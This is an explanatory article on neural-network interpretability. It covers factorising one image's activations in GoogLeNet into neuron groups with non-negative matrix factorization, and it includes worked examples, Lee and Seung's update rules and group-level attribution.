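# Grouping the neurons active on one input into interpretable clusters

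## What a group of neurons is and why it is built for one input

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A network is made of layers of small computing units called neurons. For each input, every neuron outputs a number called its activation. A single image or prompt produces far more activations than a person can read. One approach is to sort the neurons active on that input into a few groups whose members act together, and then explain each group. Researchers developed this approach for image classifiers in 2018 and have since extended it to language models.

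### The activation cube

A classifier, a network that scores an image against a fixed list of categories, might be given a photograph of a puppy beside a kitten. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced one such network, GoogLeNet. It takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, passes it through 22 layers and outputs 1,000 scores, including one for "Labrador retriever" and one for "tiger cat". The pixels and scores have plain meanings, but the hidden layers between them do not.

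GoogLeNet runs the same detectors at every position of the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats each hidden layer as a three-dimensional cube of activations. Two axes give the horizontal and vertical position, and the third gives the channel, which is one detector with its outputs at all positions. Each cell, A[x, y, c], holds the activation of one neuron, the one in channel c at position (x, y). The layer that Szegedy and colleagues label 4d has 14 × 14 = 196 positions and 528 channels, or 103,488 neurons.

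There are three natural ways to slice the cube. Slicing by position takes all 528 channels at each spot, which gives 196 slices. Like a heatmap, these slices show where in the photograph something mattered, but they merge every detector active there. If a floppy ear and a patch of brown fur fall within the same square, the slice has one number for both.

Slicing by channel takes one detector over all 196 positions. A reader can learn that a floppy-ear detector raised the score for Labrador retriever, but not which part of the picture activated it. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues consider the detector and its location together much more interesting than the detector alone, and neither way of slicing gives both. Slicing by single neuron gives both and keeps everything, but it produces a list of 103,488 entries.

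### How many items a person can use

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues write that even hundreds of channels can overwhelm a user. Sorting them by importance helps only partly, because a long tail of channels each shift the output slightly, and a person would need hours to audit them. Better names make each neuron easier to understand, but a person would still have to read through a hundred thousand of them. In a blog post, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) point out that "neuron 538 fired a little bit" is of little use even to an expert, whereas anyone can make some sense of a floppy-ear detector firing.

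A later experiment suggests roughly where the limit lies. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), researchers recruited 125 participants online, showed them photographs with a list of named concepts, and asked which concepts were present. Participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts in the image when the list had 8 concepts, 61.0% when it had 16, and 56.8% when it had 32. The median time per image rose from 17.4 seconds for the shortest list to 46.2 for the longest. 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. The researchers recommend using fewer than 32.

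For groups of neurons, 32 looks more like an upper limit than a size to aim for, because the lists held everyday words, which are easier to take in than neurons that somebody still has to interpret. Participants also had to pick the classifier's answer from four options, and the length of the list made almost no difference to their accuracy, which stayed between 63% and 65%.

### Why one image's activations fall into groups

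Grouping can only work if the activations on one image have some pattern. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues expect one because many channels and positions are highly correlated, so it makes sense to treat them as one item, and because many others are so weakly active that an overview can leave them out.

Inactivity is easy to measure in GoogLeNet because its neurons end in a rectifier (ReLU), a function that replaces every negative number with zero. Shi and Chu (2017), in *Speeding up Convolutional Neural Networks By Exploiting the Sparsity of Rectifier Units*, trained GoogLeNet and two older image networks and found that roughly 50% to 95% of rectifier outputs were zero, depending on the layer. *Distill-Net* (2018) also counted small activations as inactive. It ran GoogLeNet on one sample input and looked for the highest cutoff below which every activation could be set to zero without changing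 the classification. This method could discard 57% of the activations in an early layer and 98% in the last of GoogLeNet's main layers.

One sample is weak evidence for a general figure, though transformers, the architecture behind current language models, behave similarly. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) reports that 6.3% of activations after the rectifier are nonzero on a given input in the image model ViT-B16, and 3.0% in the language model T5-Base. It also finds that larger transformers are sparser. Inactivity does not solve the problem by itself, because the last main layer of GoogLeNet has 7 × 7 × 1,024 = 50,176 neurons, and 2% of that is still about a thousand.

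The remaining thousand neurons can be reduced to a dozen groups only if they vary together. *GhostNet* (2019) took three pairs of similar-looking channels from the first block of ResNet-50, another image classifier, and trained a small filter to compute one member of each pair from the other. The errors were tiny, but the researchers had picked these pairs for their likeness, from a layer that handles simple visual patterns.

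*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) gives more direct evidence from DINOv2, a vision transformer that cuts an image into patches and computes a long list of activations for each patch. For one image at a time, the researchers computed the principal components, which are the directions along which the patches' activations differ most. A few components accounted for most of the variation across the image. When the researchers displayed the top three as colours over the image, the colours followed the outlines of objects. Nearness in the image alone does not explain this, because the maps stayed smooth after the researchers removed the components that encode position.

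### New groups for every image

A group combines positions with channels, such as the floppy-ear and brown-fur channels at the squares where the puppy's head is. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues find their groups by matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers with a few simple patterns, and they compute a new set for every image. They write that reusing the groups from one image on another would not be effective, because the groups are meant to explain what the network did with that particular image.

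The positions in a group are clearly specific to one image, since the squares that held the puppy's head may hold grass in the next photograph. This is less clear for the channels, because ear and fur detectors could well act together in any picture of a dog, and the article includes no measurement that would settle it. The article mentions research on directions that keep their meaning across images, and suggests that these would be especially helpful for comparing several examples or models.

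Using fewer groups loses information. A group describes all its neurons by one common pattern, and whatever a neuron did beyond that pattern is left in the residual, the part of the activations that the groups do not reproduce. With as many groups as neurons, there would be no residual but also no simplification. A single group would merge the puppy and the kitten. The natural slicings fix this trade-off in advance, whereas a factorization lets the researcher choose what the groups should preserve best, such as what the network detected or what caused its answer. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues claim that factorization gives a better trade-off for this reason, but acknowledge that any grouping loses some information.

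### Hard and weighted groups

A hard partition puts each neuron in exactly one group. Weighted groups can overlap, so a neuron's activation can be split among several of them. Suppose a fur channel outputs 5 at a square where the puppy and the kitten touch. A hard partition has to assign the whole 5 to one animal's group, while a weighted grouping can assign 3 to the puppy's group and 2 to the kitten's.

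Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, write both kinds as versions of one problem. Put the activations in a matrix A, with a column for each channel and a row for each item; for a single image, the items are the positions. Then look for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

A ≈ UVᵀ

Each column of V is one group's recipe of channels. Each row of U states how much of every group is present in that item. The methods differ in what they allow the two matrices to contain:

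- K-means clustering allows a single 1 in each row of U and zeros elsewhere, so each position goes to one group with all its neurons. This is a hard partition.
- Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows any numbers in U and V that are not negative, so a position can mix several groups.
- A sparse autoencoder computes U with a neural network and limits how many of its entries may differ from zero.

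Fel and colleagues compared K-means and NMF on ten image categories, with 16,000 images each. On ResNet-50, K-means left a relative error of 0.66 and NMF left 0.57, so NMF's overlapping groups preserved more of the activations. The hard partition from K-means was simpler to read, with 95% of the entries in U equal to zero against 44% for NMF. Because these runs pooled thousands of images, the exact figures may not hold for a single photograph, but NMF's advantage in accuracy should. When no activation is negative, every K-means solution is also a permitted NMF solution, so the best NMF solution with the same number of groups can never have the larger error.

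Most grouping methods for images produce weighted groups. A neuron is a member of such a group only in the sense that its weight in the group is large, and it may also belong to other groups.

### Attribution, feature visualization and learned features

Grouping neurons does not show what each group responds to or what effect it has. Attribution estimates the effect, measured as how much a neuron, channel or group contributed to an output. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues multiply the activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output rises as the activation rises. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 therefore has an attribution of 0.6. For a group, they add up these products, using the group's share of each activation. The calculation treats the network as linear, and they acknowledge recent work that found many attribution methods unreliable.

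Feature visualization produces a picture of what a neuron, channel or group responds to. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the chosen activation. The same procedure works for many neurons at once. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) optimises one image to raise the summed activation of all the neurons identified as contributing to a prediction.

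A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and reports no subtle trait shared by the cats and cars that would explain this. Researchers dispute how far single neurons have single meanings, but a reader cannot tell from the activation of a neuron like this one alone whether the picture shows a cat or a car. The reader often can tell from the other neurons active on the same image, which is another reason to read the active neurons as a group.

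Learned features can be grouped instead of neurons. To find these features, researchers train a second model on the network's activations. This model is often a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild the activations from a list of numbers that are nearly all zero on any one input. Each number measures one learned feature, which is a direction in the space of activations, or a weighted combination of neurons. A transcoder is similar but predicts a layer's output from its input. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, warn that the same sparse autoencoder can learn very different features from the same data when only the random seed changes.

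### The order of the work

The researcher first chooses the units to group, which are neurons or channels in an image network and usually learned features in a language model. The researcher then groups the units that are active on the chosen input and measures what each group does to the output, either by attribution or by changing the group's activations and running the network again. Each group then needs a label, which may be an optimised picture or a short description in words. Some methods for language models instead start with a written description of every unit and group the units by what the descriptions have in common. Finally, the researcher checks the result, for example by computing the groups again to see whether the same ones come back, or by testing whether a group's label predicts the effect of switching the group off.

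## Factorising the activations of one image

The usual way to form groups for an image classifier is non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). The researcher supplies one layer's activations on one image and the number of groups. The method needs no labels or other images.

### From the cube to two small matrices

Factorisation works on a matrix, so the researcher first flattens the two spatial axes of the activation cube into one list of positions. A layer with height h, width w and c channels becomes a matrix A with h × w rows and c columns, where each row holds all the channel activations at one position. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, use the same flattening and point out that it discards the spatial arrangement. Shuffling the rows would leave the groups unchanged. The method does not favour patches, so if a heatmap forms a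 neat patch over the puppy's head, that is because neighbouring positions had similar activations.

The researcher then chooses the number of groups, k, and looks for two matrices S and C, with no negative entries, that make the total squared error as small as possible:

minimise ‖A − SC‖² = Σ (A[p, c] − (SC)[p, c])², with S ≥ 0 and C ≥ 0

S (for space) and C (for channels) are the U and Vᵀ of the previous section, renamed. Each row of C gives the weight of every channel in one group. The matching column of S gives that group's strength at every position, so the researcher can reshape it into an h × w grid and lay it over the photograph as a heatmap. Multiplying a group's column of S by its row of C gives that group's contribution to every neuron's activation. The contributions of all the groups add up to SC, and the residual is A − SC.

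### A worked example

Take an imaginary layer with four channels and only four positions.

| Position | Floppy ear | Brown fur | Whiskers | Striped fur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The two dog channels are always in the ratio 2 to 1, and the two cat channels are always in the ratio 3 to 1. Position 4 contains both animals. Two groups are enough to rebuild the table exactly.

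| Group | Recipe (row of C) | Heatmap (column of S) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0, 1) |
| Cat | (0, 0, 3, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

The rows of S are therefore (2, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Position 1 is twice the dog recipe, and position 4 is the sum of the dog and cat recipes, (2, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 3, 1) = (2, 1, 3, 1). The person reading the recipes supplies the names "dog" and "cat", since NMF returns only numbers.

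The fit is much worse with a single group. The squares of the sixteen activations add up to 50, and the best single recipe, roughly (2, 1, 1.10, 0.37), accounts for 33.7 of that, or 67%. Its heatmap is about (1.58, 0.79, 0.58, 1.37). Because one recipe has to cover both animals, it reconstructs a whisker activation of 1.73 at position 1, where the actual activation is 0.

### How the updates find the groups

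Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, give a short procedure for finding S and C. It fills both matrices with positive numbers and then applies two rules in turn, over and over:

C[k, c] ← C[k, c] × (SᵀA)[k, c] / (SᵀSC)[k, c]

S[p, k] ← S[p, k] × (ACᵀ)[p, k] / (SCCᵀ)[p, k]

In each fraction, the numerator comes from the real activations A and the denominator from the current approximation SC. If the approximation is too small, the fraction is above 1 and the weight grows; if it is too large, the weight shrinks. If SC already equals A, every fraction is 1 and the weights don't change. Multiplying a positive weight by a non-negative fraction can't make it negative, so the rules need no separate step to keep the weights non-negative.

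In the worked example, suppose S already has its correct values and every entry of C starts at 1. For the dog group, SᵀA is (12, 6, 3, 1) and SᵀSC is 7 in every channel, so one step changes the recipe from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (1.71, 0.86, 0.43, 0.14). For the cat group, the corresponding numbers are (2, 1, 6, 2) and 3, and the recipe becomes (0.67, 0.33, 2.00, 0.67). The squared error falls from 24 to 3.7. A second step gives (1.88, 0.94, 0.28, 0.09) and (0.44, 0.22, 2.71, 0.90), which are closer still to the exact recipes. A real run would also adjust S between these steps.

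The rules are a form of gradient descent, which moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error. Ordinary gradient descent needs a step size, and convergence depends heavily on choosing it well. Lee and Seung set a separate step size for each weight, C[k, c] / (SᵀSC)[k, c], which turns the usual subtraction into a multiplication. Although these steps are not small, they never increase the error. The proof constructs a simpler curve that touches the true error at the current weights and lies on or above it everywhere else. Each update moves to the lowest point of that curve, which is no higher than the starting error, and the true error there is no higher than the curve. *Lee and Seung (2000)’s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Cho, 2025) is a supplementary guide to the proofs.

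Even if the error never rises, it can settle above its lowest possible value. With S fixed, the error as a function of C is shaped like a single bowl, and the same is true for S with C fixed. When both vary, however, the error can have several separate low points. Lee and Seung therefore call it unrealistic to expect to find the best overall solution. *Semidefinite Programming Based Preconditioning for More Robust Near-Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2013) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, and that most NMF algorithms come with no guarantee. It adds that their success in applications suggests real problems may be easier than the worst case.

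### The published notebook

The code released with *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* includes a notebook called Neuron Groups, built on Lucid, a library for visualising neural networks. The notebook applies the method to GoogLeNet as follows.

1. The notebook loads a photograph of a dog and a cat, runs the network on it, and reads the activations of layer 4d, which the code calls mixed4d.
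2. It sends them to NMF with six groups, through a wrapper around scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library. S comes back as six heatmaps and C as six lists of channel weights.
3. It finds the horizontal position where each heatmap peaks and sorts the groups from left to right. Their order on the screen therefore reflects place in the photograph and has nothing to do with importance.
4. It optimises a small picture for each group and estimates each group's effect on the scores for "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat".
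5. It draws the six heatmaps in six evenly spaced colours. When the user points at a group's picture, that group's heatmap alone appears over the photograph.

A companion notebook, Lucid's *Activation Grids*, factorises the same layer on the same photograph into six groups. It prints the size of S as 196 by 6, and 196 matches the number of positions that Szegedy and colleagues give for layer 4d. S has 196 × 6 = 1,176 entries and C has 6 × 528 = 3,168. Together they have 4,344 entries, about 24 times fewer than the 103,488 activations in A. The screen shows the user six heatmaps and six pictures instead of these numbers. In the four-by-four example, however, S and C together held sixteen numbers, as many as A.

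The notebook does not print the squared error, so a user cannot tell how much of the layer's activity the six groups leave out. This check takes one line of code and is worth adding, because the display looks equally tidy whether the residual is 5% or 50%.

### Why NMF and not principal components or k-means

Principal component analysis (PCA) also approximates A by a product of two small matrices, but it allows negative numbers. In Collins and colleagues' formulation, PCA finds the approximation with the smallest squared error for any given number of components, so NMF can at best match that error. However, PCA's positive and negative entries cancel, which makes a single component hard to interpret.

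In the worked example, the first component is the single recipe from before, (2, 1, 1.10, 0.37), and the second is (−2, −1, 4.10, 1.37). Together they rebuild the table exactly, as NMF does. But position 3, which contains only a cat, is rebuilt from 0.58 of each component. The first adds 1.15 of floppy ear and the second cancels it. A reader who looked only at the first component would conclude that there was some dog at position 3.

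K-means has the opposite problem because it is a hard partition. It describes all the positions in a cluster by their average. The best two clusters here are positions 1 and 2, with the average (3, 1.5, 0, 0), and positions 3 and 4, with the average (1, 0.5, 3, 1). This leaves a squared error of 5, or 10% of the total. The cat cluster now includes a floppy ear from position 4, and the difference in strength between positions 1 and 2 is lost.

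NMF allows groups to overlap, but their contributions can only add, so one group cannot cancel another. This makes the groups easier to interpret, but does not show that they better match what the network computes. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues acknowledge that NMF represents activations less efficiently than a factorisation that allows negative values. They prefer NMF because, in their experience, its groups "seem more independent and semantically meaningful", but they report no measurements to support this.

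In *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018) repeated a well-known experiment by Lee and Seung on 13,232 photographs of faces, each 101 pixels square. They ran the multiplicative updates for 5,000 iterations and obtained 49 components, which contained parts of faces. This makes it plausible that NMF also finds parts in one image's activations, but it doesn't test that, because the experiment factorised the pixels of thousands of images at once.

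### Choosing the layer

NMF can only separate what the chosen layer represents separately. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) gives an overview of GoogLeNet's layers, based on activations from a million images. The early layer mixed3b represents textures and simple patterns. By mixed4c, the network represents individual concepts such as eyes, leaves and water, which many classes share. In mixed5b, just before the output, the concepts come close to the classes themselves. For example, sand and water are distinct in mixed4c, where both support the class "sandbar", but appear fused into one activation in mixed5b. At mixed4d, separate activations for windows, cranes and water still support the class "fireboat". This makes mixed4d a sensible choice for a photograph with two animals, although the notebook gives no reason for using it.

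Later layers give more meaningful groups, but their heatmaps are coarser because they have fewer positions. GoogLeNet has 28 × 28 positions in mixed3b, 14 × 14 in mixed4d and 7 × 7 in mixed5b. Collins and colleagues used the deepest convolutional layer of another classifier, VGG-19, and got blobs that did not line up exactly with the objects. They also tried several layers and found clear differences between blocks, but within a block the later layer was not always better.

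A middle layer does not suit every network. In *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*, Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018) applied the same method to a small network that distinguishes two types of white blood cell. They factorised its second convolutional layer, which has 32 channels, into six groups. The network's optimised pictures became difficult to interpret after the sixth of its ten convolutional layers. They suggest that the late layers respond to the abstract difference between the two cell types, which may not resemble anything a person would recognise.

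Groups that follow edges or a texture wherever they occur suggest that the layer is too early. A group that covers both an object and its usual surroundings suggests that the layer is too late or that there are too few groups.

Running NMF separately on two layers gives two unrelated sets of groups. To trace how early groups combine into later ones, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues factorise the later layer first. They then split each activation in the earlier layer into one entry for each later group, in proportion to the estimated size of its effect on that group. NMF on the enlarged matrix tends to separate activations of the same channel that affect different later groups. They write that they are not confident this is the best method.

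### Choosing the number of groups

Researchers cannot choose the number of groups, k, by minimising the squared error alone. An additional group can always have zero weight everywhere, so the best achievable error never rises as k grows.

Collins and colleagues factorised small sets of related photographs, each set together, and raised k, the number of groups. In photographs of a gymnast, a single group covered most of the body. Two groups separated the midsection from the limbs, three also separated the arms from the legs, and a fourth covered the beam. For some sets, however, a single group might cover the background instead of the object.

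They also scored the groups by how well the heatmaps overlapped with object parts that people had outlined by hand. The best k was usually between 3 and 5, though this depends partly on how finely people had drawn the parts. On photographs of motorbikes, two of the three groups seemed to match "wheel", and the heatmaps showed that one covered the top of the wheel and the other the bottom. The score could not reflect that distinction. A fourth group then picked out riders, who appeared in 60% of the motorbike images. A k of 3 to 5 is therefore a reasonable starting point for a photograph with one main object, but a photograph with two animals and a background may need more.

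The Lucid notebook uses six groups for the dog and cat and five for a second photograph, of flowers, and gives no reason for either number. A practical approach is to try several values of k and compare the results. k is probably too low if one heatmap highlights two unrelated things, and probably too high if two groups have nearly the same recipe or heatmap. In the worked example, two groups already explain everything, so a third could only split the dog or the cat.

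### The starting point and the scale

Because the updates find only a nearby low point, the initial S and C can affect the groups. In the extreme case where both groups start with the same recipe and heatmap, the updates change them identically at every step, so they never separate. In the worked example, such a run would stop at 67%. A random start avoids this, but different random starts may lead to different groups. Collins and colleagues repeated their factorizations from several starts and showed the spread in their scores.

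The Lucid notebook specifies only the method and the number of groups, and leaves the other settings to scikit-learn's defaults. The default solver is coordinate descent, which reduces the same squared error as Lee and Seung's algorithm but takes different steps. When there were fewer groups than channels, older releases computed the starting matrices from the data by a method called NNDSVD. Since version 1.1, scikit-learn has used a variant that replaces the zeros in those matrices with the average activation, so the same notebook could produce somewhat different groups with a newer release.

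The multiplicative rules cannot change a zero, because zero times anything is zero, so a channel that starts outside a group stays outside it. The scikit-learn *Source code for sklearn.decomposition.nmf* includes a warning that combining these rules with plain NNDSVD gives poorer results for this reason. A start computed from the data also gives nearly the same answer on every run, which is convenient, but this agreement is no evidence that other starts would agree. A later section covers proper tests of stability.

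The sizes of the numbers in S and C are partly arbitrary too. Doubling the dog recipe to (4, 2, 0, 0) and halving its heatmap to (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5) leaves the product unchanged, so a group with a brighter heatmap is not necessarily more active. The Neuron Groups notebook divides all six heatmaps by one common number, whereas *Activation Grids* divides each by its own maximum, so the same groups would look different in the two displays. A safer way to compare groups is to multiply the sum of each group's heatmap by the sum of its recipe. This gives 4 × 3 = 12 for the dog group and 2 × 4 = 8 for the cat group, which add up to the 20 units of activation in the table.

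The scale of the channels themselves has a larger effect, because it can change which groups come out. Under squared error, a channel whose activations are ten times larger counts a hundred times as much, and one very active channel may take a whole group for itself. The notebook passes the activations to NMF without rescaling them. A researcher who sees such a group can divide each channel by its typical size first, or switch to the other error measure for which Lee and Seung give updates:

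D = Σ (A log(A / SC) − A + SC)

Under D the same channel would count only ten times as much.

### When different groups fit equally well

More than one set of groups may achieve the lowest possible error. Suppose the dog and the cat overlap at every position, so the activations are (4, 2, 3, 1), (2, 1, 6, 2) and (6, 3, 9, 3). At least two factorizations reproduce these three rows exactly.

| | One recipe per animal | Mixed recipes |
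|---|---|---|
| Recipes | (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 1) | (4, 2, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 6, 2) |
| Amounts at position 1 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Amounts at position 2 | 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
| Amounts at position 3 | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 |

Both solutions are non-negative and have zero error, so NMF's criteria do not separate them. Many other solutions lie between them. A user shown the mixed recipes would see a "mostly dog" group and a "mostly cat" group with clean heatmaps, and could not tell that a more natural division existed.

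Fu and colleagues explain that every factorization SC has infinitely many alternatives, because (SQ)(Q⁻¹C) equals SC for any invertible k × k matrix Q. Requiring SQ and Q⁻¹C to be non-negative rules out many choices of Q, and sometimes all except those that only reorder or rescale the groups.

Non-negativity rules out all the other factorisations in the first worked example, for two reasons. Positions 1 and 3 each contain one animal, and no non-negative mixture of mixed recipes can produce the zero whiskers at position 1 or the zero floppy ear at position 3. Each animal also has channels that the other lacks, so making the dog recipe purer than (2, 1, 0, 0) would require a negative whisker weight. In the three-position example, each animal still has channels that the other lacks, but no position contains only one animal.

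Mathematicians call the first condition separability. In satellite imaging, it is called the pure-pixel assumption and means that every material on the ground fills at least one pixel by itself. In document analysis, it means that each topic has a word that no other topic uses. *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2011) proves that an algorithm can find a separable factorization, if one exists, in time polynomial in the size of the matrix. *A Provably Correct and Robust Algorithm for Convolutive Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2019) describes separable NMF as the only version known to be both tractable and unique, but notes that the assumption is strong and often fails.

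Algorithms for separable NMF take their recipes from the data. On the three overlapping positions, they would choose the activations at positions 1 and 2, which are the mixed recipes. A rule that always returns the same answer can therefore still be wrong if its assumption is false. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) describes a weaker requirement, that the positions contain sufficiently varied mixtures, but the overlapping example does not meet that either.

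No source here measures how often a classifier's layers contain pure positions. Pure positions are probably rarer in late layers, where each position responds to a larger part of the image and is more likely to include both animals. The groups should therefore be more reliable when the puppy and the kitten sit apart in the photograph than when they are curled up together.

### Activations that can be negative

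NMF needs non-negative input, so it suits GoogLeNet, whose rectifiers set negative activations to zero. In most transformers, each layer adds its output to a running total that can have either sign, and many transformers also use smoother activation functions that let small negative values through. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* suggests factorising gradients to find groups that would change the network's behaviour, or attributions to find groups that caused it. Both can be negative, even in GoogLeNet.

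A product of non-negative matrices has no negative entries. If the floppy-ear channel output −2 at position 3, the closest value NMF could reach would be 0, leaving a squared error of 4 regardless of the number of groups. The update rules would also no longer guarantee non-negative weights, because a negative entry in SᵀA can make a weight negative.

The simplest remedy is to set negative activations to zero, but this discards whatever information they carried. Adding a constant to every activation keeps the information but creates a uniform background that the groups must also represent. A better option is to split each channel into two columns, one for its positive part and one for the size of its negative part. A layer with 528 channels then has 1,056 columns, all non-negative, so ordinary NMF applies. Subtracting the negative half of each recipe from the positive half then gives a recipe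 with positive and negative weights.

Semi-NMF, discussed in a later section, allows signed recipes and keeps only the heatmaps non-negative. It can therefore represent negative activations, but it brings back some of the cancellation that made PCA hard to read and weakens the case for a unique answer. Even the first worked example now has other exact solutions. The dog recipe can become (2, 1, −1.5, −0.5) while the cat recipe stays at (0, 0, 3, 1). Position 1 is then two parts dog and one part cat, because the cat group has to cancel the negative entries in the dog recipe. As a result, the cat's heatmap shows a cat where the photograph has none. Fu and colleagues write that many of the uniqueness results for NMF extend to models with one signed factor. Those results depend on extra conditions or a different criterion for choosing among solutions, since this answer and the original both have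 zero squared error.

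## Measuring what a group does to the output

A network can detect things that have little to do with its answer. Fel and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a St Bernard, where the grass may be prominent in the activations but unimportant for recognising the dog. Each group therefore needs an attribution, which measures its effect on the output, as well as a heatmap and a recipe.

### Activation times gradient for a whole group

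Let G be a matrix of the same shape as A that holds the gradient of the score for each neuron. Group k's share of an activation is S[p, k] × C[k, c], so its attribution is

attribution of group k = Σ S[p, k] × C[k, c] × G[p, c], summed over all positions and channels.

This is the dot product of the group's activations with the gradient. Because A is the sum of the groups' activations and the residual R, multiplying every term by G and adding up gives a sum rule:

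Σ A × G = (attributions of all the groups) + Σ R × G

In the worked example, suppose the score is the one for "Labrador retriever" and the gradient is (0.5, 1, −0.5, 0) at every position. One unit of the dog recipe contributes 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2, and the dog's heatmap adds up to 4 units, so the dog group contributes 4 × 2 = 8. One unit of the cat recipe contributes 3 × (−0.5) + 1 × 0 = −1.5, and the cat's heatmap adds up to 2 units, so the cat group contributes 2 × (−1.5) = −3. The two groups rebuild the table exactly, so the residual is zero and the total is 8 − 3 = 5. Unlike the brightness of a heatmap, these contributions do not depend on a group's arbitrary scale.

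With only one group, the best single recipe receives about +6.3 and the residual receives −1.3, so a user who saw only the group would overestimate the layer's support for the Labrador. Even a residual with a small squared error can have a large attribution, because squared error ignores the gradient. A missed activation of 0.1 with a gradient of 50 would contribute 5, as much as the whole layer in this example.

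The Neuron Groups notebook from Lucid computes attributions in this way for the photograph of a dog and a cat. It uses the scores before the softmax, which turns them into probabilities in the final step. Since probabilities add up to one, the gradient of a probability would also reflect changes in the other classes. The groups run from left to right across the photograph, and the last column is the first score minus the second.

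| Group | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 | 4.07 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 | −1.71 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 | −2.89 |

Groups 1 and 2 account for most of the support for the Labrador. Group 4 raises both scores almost equally, so it has little effect on the gap between them. Group 3 lowers the Labrador's score but lowers the cat's further, which still favours the Labrador. Group 6 favours the cat mainly by lowering the Labrador's score. The notebook does not calculate the residual's attribution, though a user could find it by subtracting the sum of the groups' attributions from Σ A × G.

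### What a heatmap over pixels leaves out

Attribution is usually shown as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected a single class. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* objects that a pixel's meaning depends heavily on its neighbours and changes with brightness or contrast. With groups, a user can ask whether the floppy ear mattered, and the same six groups work for any of the 1,000 classes because only the gradient has to be recomputed.

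Groups also reveal effects that partly cancel at the same position. Position 4 of the worked example contains both animals. The dog group adds 2 there and the cat group subtracts 1.5, so a map with one number per position would show only +0.5. A user might conclude that the position hardly mattered.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) examined a photograph of a basketball scene that its network had misclassified as "volleyball". Pixel maps did not make the reason clear, but a breakdown by learned features showed that a ball, jerseys, a person in a shirt and limbs supported both classes, while each class also had a feature of its own.

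### Activations, gradients or attributions

So far the groups have come from the activations, and attribution has been used only afterwards. We could instead factorise the gradients to find what would change the output, or the attributions to find what caused it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also allows a compromise between the three.

The gradient in the worked example is the same at every position, so factorising it requires only one group, spread evenly over the image. That group includes a negative weight for whiskers even at positions 1 and 2, where there are none. The weight describes the effect whiskers would have if they appeared there. This is useful for finding a change that would alter the answer, but misleading as a description of the photograph.

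Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives the attributions:

| Position | Floppy ear | Brown fur | Whiskers | Striped fur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 |

Striped fur has disappeared because it had no effect on this score. Floppy ear and brown fur now count equally, although the ear channel was twice as active. The drawback is that these groups are specific to one class. A user asking about "tiger cat" would have to factorise a new table and might get different groups, whereas groups made from activations stay the same whichever class the user asks about.

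*FACE* (2025) factorises activations with NMF and adds a term to the error to keep the network's predictions on the rebuilt activations close to its original predictions. The groups still describe what the network detected, but leaving out something the classifier relied on increases the error.

### Making signed values fit

NMF cannot use the negative entries directly. One solution, described earlier, is to split each channel into two columns. Another is to put the absolute values of the negative parts in extra rows below the positive parts. The worked example then becomes a table of eight rows and four columns, which NMF can rebuild exactly from the recipes (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). The first recipe has the heatmap (2, 1, 0, 1) in the positive half, and the second has (0, 0, 1.5, 1.5) in the negative half. Restoring the signs and adding up each group's entries gives +8 and −3 again.

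With extra rows, a group has one recipe and two heatmaps, one for where it raised the score and one for where it lowered it. With extra columns, a group has one heatmap, but its recipe can combine channels that raise the score with channels that lower it.

Some researchers discard the negative values. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, average the attributions over all channels at each position. They set the activations to zero where the average is negative and multiply them by the average elsewhere, then run NMF. This is simple, but it keeps or zeroes all channels at a position together. In the worked example, position 4 has a small positive average, so the whiskers there would stay in the table and appear to support the Labrador, even though they lower its score.

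### What attribution groups revealed in a video game

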